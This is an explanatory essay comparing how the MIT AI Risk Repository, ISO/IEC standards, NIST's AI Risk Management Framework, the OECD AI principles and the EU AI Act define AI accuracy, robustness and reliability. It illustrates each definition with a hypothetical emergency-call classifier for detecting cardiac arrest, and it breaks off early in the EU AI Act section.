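# Reliability, robustness and accuracy of AI systems: how the main frameworks define them and how testing is meant to establish them

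## What counts as a reliability or robustness failure

An AI system needs accuracy, robustness and reliability to do its job. Accuracy is how close its outputs come to the true or accepted values. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when conditions change. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Standards bodies and legislators word these definitions differently, sometimes with practical consequences. A failure in any of the three can harm people even when nobody has attacked or misused the system, as when a program that reads X-rays overlooks a tumour or a translation tool drops the word "not" from a drug leaflet.

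### An example system

To illustrate the terms, suppose a dispatch centre runs a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, on its emergency calls. It processes calls in German and flags likely cardiac arrests on the dispatcher's screen, meaning cases where the patient's heart has stopped pumping blood. Minutes decide whether the patient survives, and callers often describe the condition badly, saying that the patient has fainted or is snoring. The classifier can miss an arrest, or it can flag a call where there is none and so divert a crew that someone else needed.

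The core of the system is a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values that turns the sound of a call into a score. Developers train the model on recorded calls, the training data, each labeled with what doctors later found. An algorithm adjusts the values until the scores fit the labels. The developers hold back other recordings, the test data, to estimate how well the model will do on new calls. If some of the test calls get into the training data, the estimate will overstate the model's performance.

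A system can fail patients even when its model is good, because the system also includes the telephone line, the software that prepares the audio, the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag, the display and, on a broad reading, the dispatcher's instructions for responding to a flag.

Every system also has a domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions it is meant to handle. Here that might be telephone calls in German, from bystanders or relatives, at any hour. It is useful to write this domain down, because a wrong answer on a call in Polish is a failure of the classifier only if somebody promised that it would handle Polish. It may well still be a failure by whoever let such calls reach the classifier.

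Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs, in kind or in frequency, from those they trained the system for. Calls about infants differ in kind if all the training recordings concern adults. Calls in a strong dialect differ in frequency if they were rare in the recordings but are common in a district the centre has just taken over. A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves the task and the right answer the same. For example, the noise of a lorry idling behind the caller, or a second of speech lost to a weak signal, doesn't change the patient's condition.

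Drift is change over time, either in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers, that can degrade a deployed model. For example, the telephone network might switch to a new compression method that makes every call sound slightly different. Or a respiratory epidemic might change what the words "he's hardly breathing" usually indicate, from cardiac arrest in the recordings to pneumonia now, even though the calls may sound the same. Testers therefore have to consider the whole life cycle, from first plan to retirement, because a fault that enters at one stage often appears at another.

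### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, a public database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partner organisations, is one place to see where such failures fit among the dangers of AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected and merged other people's lists of risks instead of starting from a theory of risk.

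In April 2024 the team searched the academic index Scopus and seven preprint servers. These searches, together with expert suggestions and the citations of papers already found, gave 17,288 unique records. A machine-learning tool ranked the records by likely relevance, so the team could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By March 2025 they had added 22 more, for a total of 65 documents and 1,612 separate risks. They left out anything not in English and any list confined to one sector, so a catalogue of risks in emergency medicine would not have qualified.

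They chose headings by best-fit framework synthesis, which means sorting the material with an existing classification and changing it where entries do not fit. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind. Its six areas included discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. It had a heading for lower performance in some languages and social groups, but no general heading for systems that do not work. In a trial on 100 risks, the most common kinds that did not fit were technical failings and security weaknesses. The team added a seventh domain for AI systems' own failures, with a subdomain now numbered 7.3 and named "Lack of capability or robustness".

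The paper's short definition covers "AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", and adds that the consequences can be serious, especially in critical applications or tasks that call for moral reasoning. Its longer description is broader and includes any failure of a system to fulfil its intended purpose. That clearly covers a classifier that misses most cardiac arrests on every kind of emergency call, quiet or noisy. The short definition covers it only on a generous reading, because the failure doesn't depend on the conditions.

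In the 2025 version of the paper, subdomain 7.3 holds 9% of the coded risks, the most of any of the 24 subdomains. It appears in 56% of the source documents, behind only unfair discrimination, privacy, and the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons. Slattery and colleagues could place 1,409 of their 1,612 risks under a domain, so 9% is about 125 entries. The 9% figure measures how often writers of taxonomies listed the problem, and a document that divides robustness into six kinds contributes six entries instead of one. The database doesn't record how likely or how severe any risk is, a limit that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

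The collection opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks. Its fourth version, from December 2025, has over 1,700, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now puts the number of source frameworks at 74 and keeps the same short definition of 7.3.

### Four situations

Slattery and colleagues find four situations in the literature in which a system does not perform as expected.

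An AI system may lack the skill that its task requires, or have it only in a crude form. The example classifier would have this problem if it could not tell snoring from agonal breathing, the slow gasps that often follow a cardiac arrest. It would then miss the arrest even when the line is clear, the caller speaks standard German and the patient is an ordinary adult. Slattery and colleagues focus on moral skill, and give the example of a hospital system that schedules patients efficiently but does not take proper account of justice.

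A system may also fail in conditions its training did not prepare it for. The paper gives two possible causes: the training data never taught the skill, or the model learned it in a fragile way that did not carry over. Suppose the training recordings included almost no calls about infants, and the score stays low when a father reports that his baby is limp and blue. The model may never have learned how parents describe a baby in arrest, or it may have learned to rely on the word "collapsed", which callers don't typically use for babies.

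Failures can also come from input disturbed by background noise, invalid data or an attacker. For example, the system flags a call from a quiet kitchen but misses the same words spoken on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

The last group is oversights, bugs and design errors, including poor choices of algorithm and missing safeguards against unintended uses. For example, a programmer might have the classifier start processing the audio only when the dispatcher asks the first question. The classifier then misses the caller's opening sentence, which is often the most informative one in the call. The model itself may be excellent, and retraining it won't fix the problem.

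These four categories overlap. Missing skill, unfamiliar conditions and disturbed input describe what goes wrong while the system runs, whereas design error describes where a fault came from. The low score for the infant, for example, is also an oversight by whoever chose the recordings. Motorway noise is also an unfamiliar condition if the training data had none. Testers still have good reason to keep noise and infants separate, because the two need different tests. A tester can study noise by adding motorway sound to a recorded call and comparing the two scores, since the right answer has not changed, but studying infants requires finding calls about them. Drift, which is not one of the four, is mostly a case of unfamiliar conditions that arise after pre-release testing has ended.

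Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk by when it arises. Half of the 7.3 entries are about risks that arise after deployment and 24% are about risks that arise before it, compared with 13% before deployment in the whole database. Writers on this kind of failure therefore trace it to development more often than writers on AI risk generally do, and testing at that stage can still prevent some failures.

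### Counting incidents

The repository records risks that people have warned of. The usual source for actual incidents is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI systems. Its *MIT* page, which sorts incidents by the repository's headings, listed 253 under subdomain 7.3 in July 2026, the most of any subdomain shown, ahead of fraud and scams (193) and unfair discrimination (115).

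The totals on that page don't show that lack of capability or robustness is the most common type of AI incident, because they cover only 988 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a fuller classification with the same headings covers 1,600. In the initiative's charts of the full dataset, malicious actors come first and the domain that contains 7.3 comes second. An older snapshot in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 426 incidents (35% of the total) to malicious actors and 22%, or roughly 270, to system failures. That is hardly more than the 261 system failures on the database's smaller page, so if the two classifications are comparable, nearly all the additional incidents in the snapshot were in other categories.

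The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period, reports about generated video, voices and images multiplied until they made up around half of the total. That growth would lower the share of capability and robustness failures even if their number stayed the same, so the fall is not evidence that AI systems have become dependable.

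A language model assigns the tags. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise the reports on each incident and tag it, then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step. Spot-checks suggested that the severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about a fifth of incidents, but this figure doesn't show how often the subdomain is wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's pages are inconsistent about how well the tool has been validated. One says that no systematic validation study is complete, while another says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. Until that article is published, the more cautious statement is the better guide. Human classifiers also make mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page,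 which covers a different taxonomy, says that two annotators classify every incident independently, but it still asks readers to report errors.

Better tags would not fix the underlying problem, which is what gets into the database. As *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, AI has no counterpart to aviation's accident investigators, and the incident databases rely mainly on news reports, which critics say have too little detail for developers to learn anything from them. Editors of the AI Incident Database concede in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

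The missed cardiac arrest in the example would probably not become an entry. The dispatcher handles the call without a flag, the patient dies, as most people do whose heart stops outside a hospital, and nobody asks what score the software gave. No journalist hears of it. The victim of a cloned-voice scam, by contrast, can describe what happened and show a bank statement. Unnoticed reliability failures are probably among the least reported incidents, though no one can say how underreported they are. Nobody can turn 253 incidents into a failure rate without also knowing how many systems were running and how often people used them.

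### Where the category ends

Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several subdomains, but a single coder put each risk under the subdomain that seemed most relevant. The 9% therefore depends partly on where the borders between subdomains are drawn.

Suppose the classifier finds fewer arrests when the caller speaks German with a Turkish accent. As with the infants, the cause is that the recordings contain too few such voices, but this failure belongs to subdomain 1.3, unequal performance across groups, because of who bears the errors. That subdomain holds only 1% of the coded risks, and a reader who searches 7.3 alone will miss them. Similarly, a robustness test that averages over all callers may pass a system that fails one group of them.

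Next, a caller plays a specially crafted sound down the line to force a false flag and draw ambulances away from somewhere else. This looks like 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks, whose description includes perturbations designed to deceive a model, but the description of 7.3 also lists adversarial inputs from a malicious attacker. The coding suggests that intent made the difference in practice, since 73% of the risks in 2.2 are coded as intentional, compared with 5% of those in 7.3. Intent works well enough for sorting risks in a catalogue but is less useful in a test, because the attacker's sound and the motorway noise may expose the same weakness, although the attacker deliberately looks for the worst case.

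False information, subdomain 3.1, is harder to separate from 7.3. If the developers add a language model that writes the dispatcher a summary, and the summary describes the patient as breathing when the caller didn't say so, 3.1 is the obvious category. But a missing flag also leaves the dispatcher with a false belief. Slattery and colleagues describe 3.1 mainly in terms of text from language models, which is probably the only way to separate the two subdomains. Plain inaccuracy is therefore classified by the type of system, with a classifier's errors under 7.3 and a chatbot's under 3.1. Many of the 105 incidents that the AI Incident Database lists under 3.1 are presumably accuracy failures.

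Whether overreliance (subdomain 5.1) counts as a reliability failure depends on what one includes in the system. After some months of good results, the dispatchers stop asking whether the patient is breathing unless the classifier flags the call. The classifier then misses a cardiac arrest, as its makers had said it sometimes would, and the patient goes without help. The classifier has still met its specification, so anyone who looks only at the software will attribute the failure to its users. But if the system includes the dispatchers' procedure, it did not fulfil its purpose, and the failure falls under subdomain 7.3.

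The oddest neighbouring category is subdomain 7.1, misaligned goals. If the developers had trained the model to agree with what dispatchers thought during the call, instead of with what doctors found afterwards, it would have learned to give no alert for the very arrests that dispatchers overlook. The fault would lie in its training target, not in a lack of skill. For a classifier, whether to call this a misaligned goal or a design error is mostly a question of wording, and the text of 7.3 does not settle it, since it counts a moral capability "not aligned with human values" as a lack of capability. The distinction matters for an AI agent that plans and acts on its own, because more skill would fix an inability but make a wrong goal more dangerous.

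### Inability and fragility under one name

A more basic complaint about 7.3 is that it combines two problems with different remedies. If a classifier cannot recognise agonal breathing, its developers need to get better recordings, change the model or decide not to deploy it. If it recognises the gasps in a kitchen but misses them beside a motorway, they can mix noise into the training recordings, filter noise from the line, or have the software withhold its classification when the signal is poor. A risk register entry of "7.3" gives the person responsible very little idea which remedy to choose, and money spent on the wrong one is wasted.

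The team could divide the heading. They split an earlier version of 7.1 because it mixed how AI systems behave with what they are capable of.

There are still decent reasons not to split 7.3. The coders worked from the wording of their sources and tried not to read anything into it. Those sources often combine distinct problems, so a finer scheme would have forced the coders to guess. For example, one risk that Slattery and colleagues quote, "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", covers both deliberate disturbance and unfamiliar conditions.

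The stronger reason is that inability and fragility often look the same from the outside. This would be true even with perfect sources, and I think it is decisive if only a catalogue is at stake.

When a classifier misses a call made from a noisy motorway, the cause may be inability, meaning it would have missed the same words in a silent room, or fragility, meaning it would have caught them without the noise. The dispatcher does not know which it was, and news reports will not include that information. To find out, somebody has to replay the call without the noise and check the score. If a catalogue of failures required this distinction before testing, many of its entries would be guesses.

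The broad heading is useful in a catalogue, where it reminds people that systems can fail at the tasks they were built for, but it is too coarse for a test plan. A tester should start with ordinary, clean input from the domain of use. If the classifier fails on that input, it lacks the skill or its design is wrong, and measuring robustness can wait. If it fails only when the input changes, it is fragile, and it is useful to learn which changes cause the failures and how large they have to be.

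### Catalogues, frameworks, principles, standards and laws

The MIT repository is a catalogue, so organisations cannot comply with it or breach it. Other documents that deal with the same failures have more authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework, which organisations follow as far as they choose. The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are commitments between governments, which carry them out through their own policies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues technical standards that are detailed enough to hold a company to through a contract or an audit. The EU AI Act is law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems and were written for narrow ones, such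 as a classifier for emergency calls.

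## How ISO, NIST and the OECD define the terms

The meaning of a contract that promises a "reliable and robust" classifier depends on whose definitions it adopts. The dispatch centre could use those of ISO, NIST or the OECD, but if it chose ISO, it would still have to pick between documents with different definitions. The EU AI Act requires accuracy and robustness from some systems but defines neither term.

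ISO issues its computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a vocabulary for AI, and *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) is a vocabulary for information technology in general. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a grouped list of qualities that a buyer can use to check whether the requirements for an AI system leave anything out. Its second edition is a draft, *Software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2025).

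### Accuracy and functional correctness

In ISO/IEC TS 5723, accuracy is a measure of how close results are to the true values or to values accepted as true. The committee took this wording from ISO 17572-1, a standard for describing locations in map databases, where error can be measured in metres. The definition fits a classifier less well, because a flag on the dispatcher's screen is either right or wrong. Closeness makes sense only for many decisions taken together or for the score behind the flag.

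The words about accepted values matter because nobody examines the patient during the call, and the crew arrives minutes later. A test can therefore only compare the classifier's flags with what doctors concluded afterwards. If a patient's heart stopped just after the caller hung up, the doctors' records will probably show an arrest, and the classifier will be marked as having missed it, even though it was right not to flag the call.

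ISO/IEC 25059 instead uses "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision its users need. Suppose the developers add a function that estimates how long ago the patient collapsed. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of its error. Its functional correctness also depends on how large an error the dispatcher can tolerate, so two centres could judge the same function differently and both be right.

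According to a note under the definition, AI systems, especially those based on machine learning, don't usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. Such a note is unusual in a quality standard, and a supplier could cite it in a dispute over wrong results. It is also true, so a requirement for correct results needs to include a figure for how often they must be correct.

### Reliability

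ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TS 5723, both published in July 2022, define reliability differently. In ISO/IEC 22989, it means consistent intended behaviour and results. In the TS 5723 wording that NIST later adopted, it means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. TS 5723 has two entries for reliability because the committee kept several definitions of some terms for different fields. A contract should therefore quote the intended definition rather than only cite the document.

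Suppose the classifier's software restarts every Sunday night and shows no flags for a few minutes. Under the time-based definition, the system is reliable over a Tuesday shift but not over a week. The 22989 definition specifies no period, so it would not settle a disagreement between the centre and the supplier. The centre could argue that nobody intended the gap, and the supplier that a gap at the same hour every week is consistent.

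A system can also have a reliability problem under 22989 without failing under the time-based definition. For example, a tester replays a recorded call with the audio starting a split second later, and the score drops below the cut-off, so the call is no longer flagged. This is a reliability problem under 22989 because practically the same call has produced two results. Under the time-based definition it is a failure only if someone had required the result to stay the same, or if the call was about a real arrest and the requirements count a missed arrest as a failure.

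Neither definition specifies what counts as a failure, which is the harder question. Every classifier misses some arrests, so none will run "without failure" for long if each miss counts. But if only crashes count, a classifier that runs all year is reliable even if it misses most arrests.

The same problem appears in ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), a sketch of a separate standard for assessing reliability. It starts from the 22989 definition but measures a "reliability level" as failure-free operation over a specified period under stated conditions, which is the time-based idea again. The *Outline* states that reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct or robust. Yet one of its examples is an assistant that proposes client meetings and double-books them. Most people would call that a wrong answer, but the *Outline* classes it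 as a reliability failure because the behaviour was not consistent and intended.

In another, more helpful example of theirs, a company builds a system on a language model from a commercial provider. The provider updates the model, the model's output no longer has the format the system expects, and the system stops working. The drafters treat this as a quality or adaptability issue in the language model and a reliability issue in the system around it. The dispatch centre would be in the same position if its supplier rented the speech recognition from someone else.

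Testers can avoid this problem by listing what counts as a failure before they start counting. For the classifier, the list might include a call for which the software produces no score, a flag that appears only after the caller has hung up, and a month in which recall, the share of real arrests that the system finds, falls below a fixed threshold. With the monthly criterion, a tester can accept that the classifier will miss individual arrests and still record a failure when it misses too many.

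### Robustness

All three ISO definitions of robustness refer to maintaining a level of performance, but they differ in how they describe the circumstances and whether they treat robustness as a degree. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the phrase "under any circumstances", and ISO/IEC TS 5723 uses "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC 25059 also uses the word "any", but defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness.

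A supplier who promises robustness as 22989 defines it is in breach as soon as the centre finds one kind of call on which the classifier does worse. Under the TS 5723 definition, the supplier would hardly ever be in breach, because it could choose a few types of mild background noise and they would count as a variety. The centre wants the classifier to work on the calls it will get, and neither definition matches that.

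None of the three definitions of robustness requires the level of performance to be high. A classifier that never flags a call misses every cardiac arrest, whether the caller is in a quiet kitchen or beside a motorway, so it meets the definitions because its performance doesn't change. A robustness figure is therefore useful only alongside the classifier's performance on ordinary calls.

The ISO documents also classify robustness differently. In 25059 it falls under reliability, together with faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability, while functional correctness falls under functional suitability. TS 5723 lists reliability and robustness side by side. The ISO/IEC reliability outline excludes robustness from the assessment, although it cites 25059. A centre that orders "a reliability assessment" might therefore receive tests with motorway noise from one laboratory and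 only a record of interruptions from another, so it is safer to order the tests by name.

Some of this wording could still change, though probably not soon. The first edition of 25059 dates from June 2023, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024). ISO's members voted on the draft second edition between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. arc42, a documentation project for software architects, lists a final draft as the successor, and a European catalogue gives July 2027 as the publication date. The draft's list of main changes includes alignment with newer standards on software quality, a quality model for AI services, and an entry for environmental sustainability, but does not mention robustness. The drafts that ISO and IEC circulated in December 2025 still refer to the 2022 edition of 22989.

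### NIST's "valid and reliable"

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A classifier that protects callers' privacy and explains every score is therefore not trustworthy if it misses most cardiac arrests.

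NIST takes its definitions in Section 3.1 from ISO. Those of accuracy, robustness and reliability come from TS 5723, and that of validation comes from ISO 9000, ISO's vocabulary for quality management. NIST introduces the definition of reliability as coming from "the same standard" as validation, but the citation next to it is to TS 5723. NIST's own contribution is the commentary, where it asks for much more than the definitions require.

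NIST asks for accuracy measures that include false positive and false negative rates, cover people and AI working together, and show that results hold beyond the training conditions. Measuring people and AI together would make the largest difference to the dispatch centre. If dispatchers keep the window with the flags minimised, the centre will recognise no more arrests than before, but the classifier's recall won't change. A test based only on the TS 5723 definition would therefore miss the problem, while a test of dispatchers and classifier together would detect it.

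NIST also says every accuracy figure should come with details of the method and a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Studio recordings of actors reading emergency scripts would not meet this requirement. Breaking the results down by type of call or caller is optional (measurements "may include" it), so a supplier can follow section 3.1 and still report a single average for everyone.

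NIST extends robustness, which it also calls generalizability, to unanticipated uses. For example, the centre might start using the scores on a busy night to decide which waiting caller to answer first. Under the TS 5723 definition, the developers could reply that queueing was never among the circumstances they had in mind. Under NIST's commentary, they bear some responsibility for that use, because a robust system should also limit the harm it does in an unexpected setting.

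Because testers cannot write a test for a use that no one has anticipated, they can check the software's fallback instead, for example whether it withholds its score when the speech is not German or when no dispatcher is on the line. That is a reasonable reading of what NIST asks for, and it is more informative for developers than a general appeal to prepare for the unexpected.

NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. If the developers mix motorway noise into the training recordings, the classifier may find more arrests beside motorways and fewer in quiet kitchens. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens, but some of the tension comes from the definition of robustness, which compares a system with its own normal performance. A classifier that does worse on quiet calls therefore has less room to get worse on noisy ones.

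The framework sets no pass marks and has no rule for settling such conflicts. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement in the context of use, and asks that this judgement take into account that some failures do more harm than others. A missed arrest would likely count for more than an unnecessary flag. NIST also suggests that people may have to intervene where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors, as is normally the case when a classifier misses an arrest.

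NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a new version is in progress, and that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.1 mentions none of these, so the deletions alone would not change the definitions, although NIST could make other changes.

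For now, version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework remains the text to use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page on AI that has since been given this title, still listed the framework under its old name at the end of September 2026. The framework's own page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces work on a version for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so these terms are also unsettled.

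### The OECD's Principle 1.4

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI system lifecycle", but does not define accuracy, robustness or reliability. None of its principles mentions accuracy. Principle 1.5 comes closest, by making those who build and run AI systems accountable for the systems' "proper functioning".

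The OECD's Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks throughout their life cycle, whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions.

The OECD's requirement that a system "function appropriately" differs from ISO's requirements and is better for some failures. When the line is very noisy, the classifier could withhold its classification and alert the dispatcher. Its recall on noisy calls would fall, so it would be less robust by any of the ISO definitions. It would arguably still be functioning appropriately in the OECD's sense, because the dispatcher would know to rely on the usual questions. But a developer can exploit this by having the software withhold its classification on every difficult call, so anyone who applies Principle 1.4 should check how many calls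 go unclassified.

The OECD also distinguishes foreseeable circumstances from unforeseeable ones, which ISO does not. A call in Polish automatically falls under "any circumstances", but it falls under "a variety of circumstances" only if someone lists it. Under the OECD principle, the call is foreseeable if the centre could have expected it, as it certainly could in a district with many Polish residents. If dispatchers stopped asking about breathing because the classifier is usually right, that would probably count as foreseeable misuse. "Other adverse conditions" is vaguer, and a strict reader could interpret it nearly as broadly as "any circumstances", although the principle requires only that the risks not be unreasonable.

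Since its revision in 2024, Principle 1.4 also calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. ISO's definitions of robustness include no such requirement. The closest match in ISO/IEC 25059 is a separate quality, intervenability, which the committee placed under security. In the dispatch centre, a supervisor would have to be able to turn off the flags mid-shift without disturbing the telephone line. The dispatchers would also have to see that the flags are off, because otherwise they might take an empty screen to mean that the patient's heart is beating.

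In the same revision, the OECD moved its text on traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5, on accountability, where it thought the text fit better. Traceability means keeping track of the data sets, processes and decisions behind a system so that people can analyse its outputs later. An auditor who reads only Principle 1.4 will now find no request for records, though nobody can find out why a flag failed to appear without the recording, the model version and the cut-off in use that day. The OECD says readers should consider the principles as a whole, so the move changes little in substance, but it makes clear that record-keeping is a duty of particular people.

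The Recommendation commits only governments and is not legally binding, so a dispatch centre would break no law by ignoring Principle 1.4. A centre that wanted to follow the principle would have to find measures and thresholds elsewhere.

### Verification and validation

In ISO 9000, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming with objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. In section 3.1, NIST quotes only the definition of validation. The OECD includes verification and validation in one phase of the life cycle but defines neither.

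A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification says that the flag must appear before the call ends, and the classifier always shows it one second before the caller hangs up. An engineer can verify this with a stopwatch, but the flag is useless because the dispatcher needed time to tell the caller how to give chest compressions. The fault is in the specification, so more checking against it won't expose the problem. Validation requires dispatchers, realistic calls and some idea of what the flag is supposed to achieve.

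Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" differently. Their validation data are recordings that they keep out of training and use to compare candidate models, choose settings such as the cut-off, or decide when to stop training. They then measure the chosen model once on the test data. Work with validation data is part of development and can be done without dispatchers.

The figures from validation data also tend to be too good, because the developers chose the model that did best on those data, and some of its lead was luck. If twenty people each guess the results of 100 coin tosses, the best of them will typically get about 59 right by luck alone. If that person guesses another 100, the expected number right is 50. The test data serve the same purpose as the second 100 tosses, provided that nobody uses them to choose anything.

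When a supplier writes that the classifier has been through "validation on thousands of real calls", the centre should ask whether the developers used those calls to select or adjust the model. If they did, the result is not a fair estimate of performance, and the process was not validation as ISO 9000 defines it.

Measurement validity is a property of the test rather than the system. A test is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Suppose the centre's recordings of cardiac arrests come from an old telephone system with a faint hum, and its other recordings come from a new one without it. A model trained on these recordings could learn to recognise the hum. It would then do very well on test calls from the same archive, and the tester would compute recall correctly from the flags, but the figure would measure the model's ability to tell the two telephone systems apart.

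Any validation that depends on such a test is unsound. But a system can also fail validation when the test is valid. The recordings may be sound and the recall figure right, yet dispatchers distrust the flags and act no sooner. A valid test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for judging whether a system is valid in NIST's sense.

### The definitions side by side

The table gives the definitions in shortened form. Entries for ISO name the document, since its documents differ.

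| Term | ISO and IEC | NIST, section 3.1 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | TS 5723: closeness to true or accepted values. 25059 has functional correctness: correct results with the precision users need | As TS 5723, with realistic test sets, both error rates, and people and AI working together | No definition, and no mention in the principles |
| Robustness | 22989: keeps its level of performance in any circumstances. TS 5723: in a variety of circumstances. 25059: the degree to which it keeps its functional correctness in any circumstances | As TS 5723, with unanticipated uses and limited harm in unexpected settings | No definition. Systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions |
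| Reliability | 22989: consistent intended behaviour and results. TS 5723: performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. 25059: a group of qualities that includes robustness | As TS 5723, up to the whole lifetime of the system | No definition |
| Verification | ISO 9000: evidence that a product meets its specified requirements | No definition | Part of a life-cycle phase, without a definition |
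| Validation | ISO 9000: evidence that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use | As ISO 9000 | Part of a life-cycle phase, without a definition |

### Whether anyone can check "any circumstances"

Read literally, the phrase is useless as a requirement. If the line goes dead after the caller's first word, no classifier can detect the arrest, so every product on the market would fail without being tested. Even if ISO did not mean to include impossible circumstances, excluding them means listing the circumstances that count, and the requirement then depends on that list.

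Even with the absurd cases gone, a tester could disprove the claim with one bad result but could never prove it, however many good results they got. Random sampling can support a narrower claim. If a tester picks 300 calls at random from the centre's traffic and the classifier handles all of them properly, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one call in a hundred, because a classifier that failed on one in a hundred would handle all 300 properly only about 5% of the time. That conclusion holds only for the centre's traffic and can't be extended to "any circumstances", because no one can draw a random sample from them.

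ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as a degree, which avoids the pass-or-fail problem but still requires a list of conditions and a weight for each. For example, a classifier might keep all of its recall in kitchens but only half of it beside motorways. On average it keeps 75% if both places count equally, but 99% if they are weighted by number of arrest calls and only one call in fifty comes from a motorway. The definition gives no reason to prefer either figure.

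This is a defect by ISO's own criteria. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations in a verifiable way, and verifiability includes being measurable and open to demonstration by objective evidence. The document lists robustness as a characteristic of trustworthiness. An expectation about "any circumstances" can't be verified in this sense, and neither can one about "a variety" of circumstances until someone specifies which ones.

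An older definition is more useful to testers because it specifies the kinds of problems to test for. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes a 2010 standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions.

The ISO committee for AI standards has in effect repaired its own definition. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a draft of standard 24029-3 on statistical robustness tests, repeats "under any circumstances" but calls it a general goal that rests on several properties. The draft then requires developers to specify which perturbations the system should withstand within its domain of use, and to set and justify thresholds. With those additions, the requirement in the example could be written so that a tester can check it. It might state that, on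 German calls from bystanders and relatives, motorway noise up to a stated loudness lowers recall by no more than a stated number of percentage points compared with the same calls without the noise.

The draft also asks for tests of perturbations in meaningful combinations, such as traffic noise on a weak signal. Someone has to choose which combinations are meaningful enough to test, because ten perturbations that can each be present or absent give 1,023 combinations, even at a fixed strength.

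Even a complete set of such tests would not prove that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions. Part 2 of the same series (ISO/IEC, 2023) distinguishes proving this from demonstrating it statistically. The series uses formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the model, for cases where the conditions vary only locally. These methods might cover every small change to one recording, but not every call that a frightened person might make.

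Keeping "any" in the vocabulary's definition of robustness has some merit, because it would be strange to limit the quality to one customer's domain of use. ISO/IEC 24029-3 uses this breadth. One of its examples is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech and cheap microphones are matters of in-domain robustness, while Austrian German is out-of-distribution. Testing the system on Austrian callers doesn't imply that it was designed for them, but it tells users what to expect.

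A drawback of the repaired requirement is that whoever defines the domain of use largely decides whether the system passes. A dispatch centre in Bavaria, a few kilometres from Salzburg, routinely takes calls from Austrians. If the supplier specifies "German as spoken in Germany", a failure on those calls no longer breaches the requirement and becomes useful information for users instead. The centre should therefore define the domain itself, or at least require the supplier to justify each exclusion.

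## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires accuracy and robustness only of high-risk systems. The example classifier is high-risk because Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment.

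Most duties fall on the provider, whoever develops the system and markets it under their own name. The dispatch centre is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the duties if the system poses no significant risk of harm, but that would be hard to argue for a program that detects cardiac arrests.

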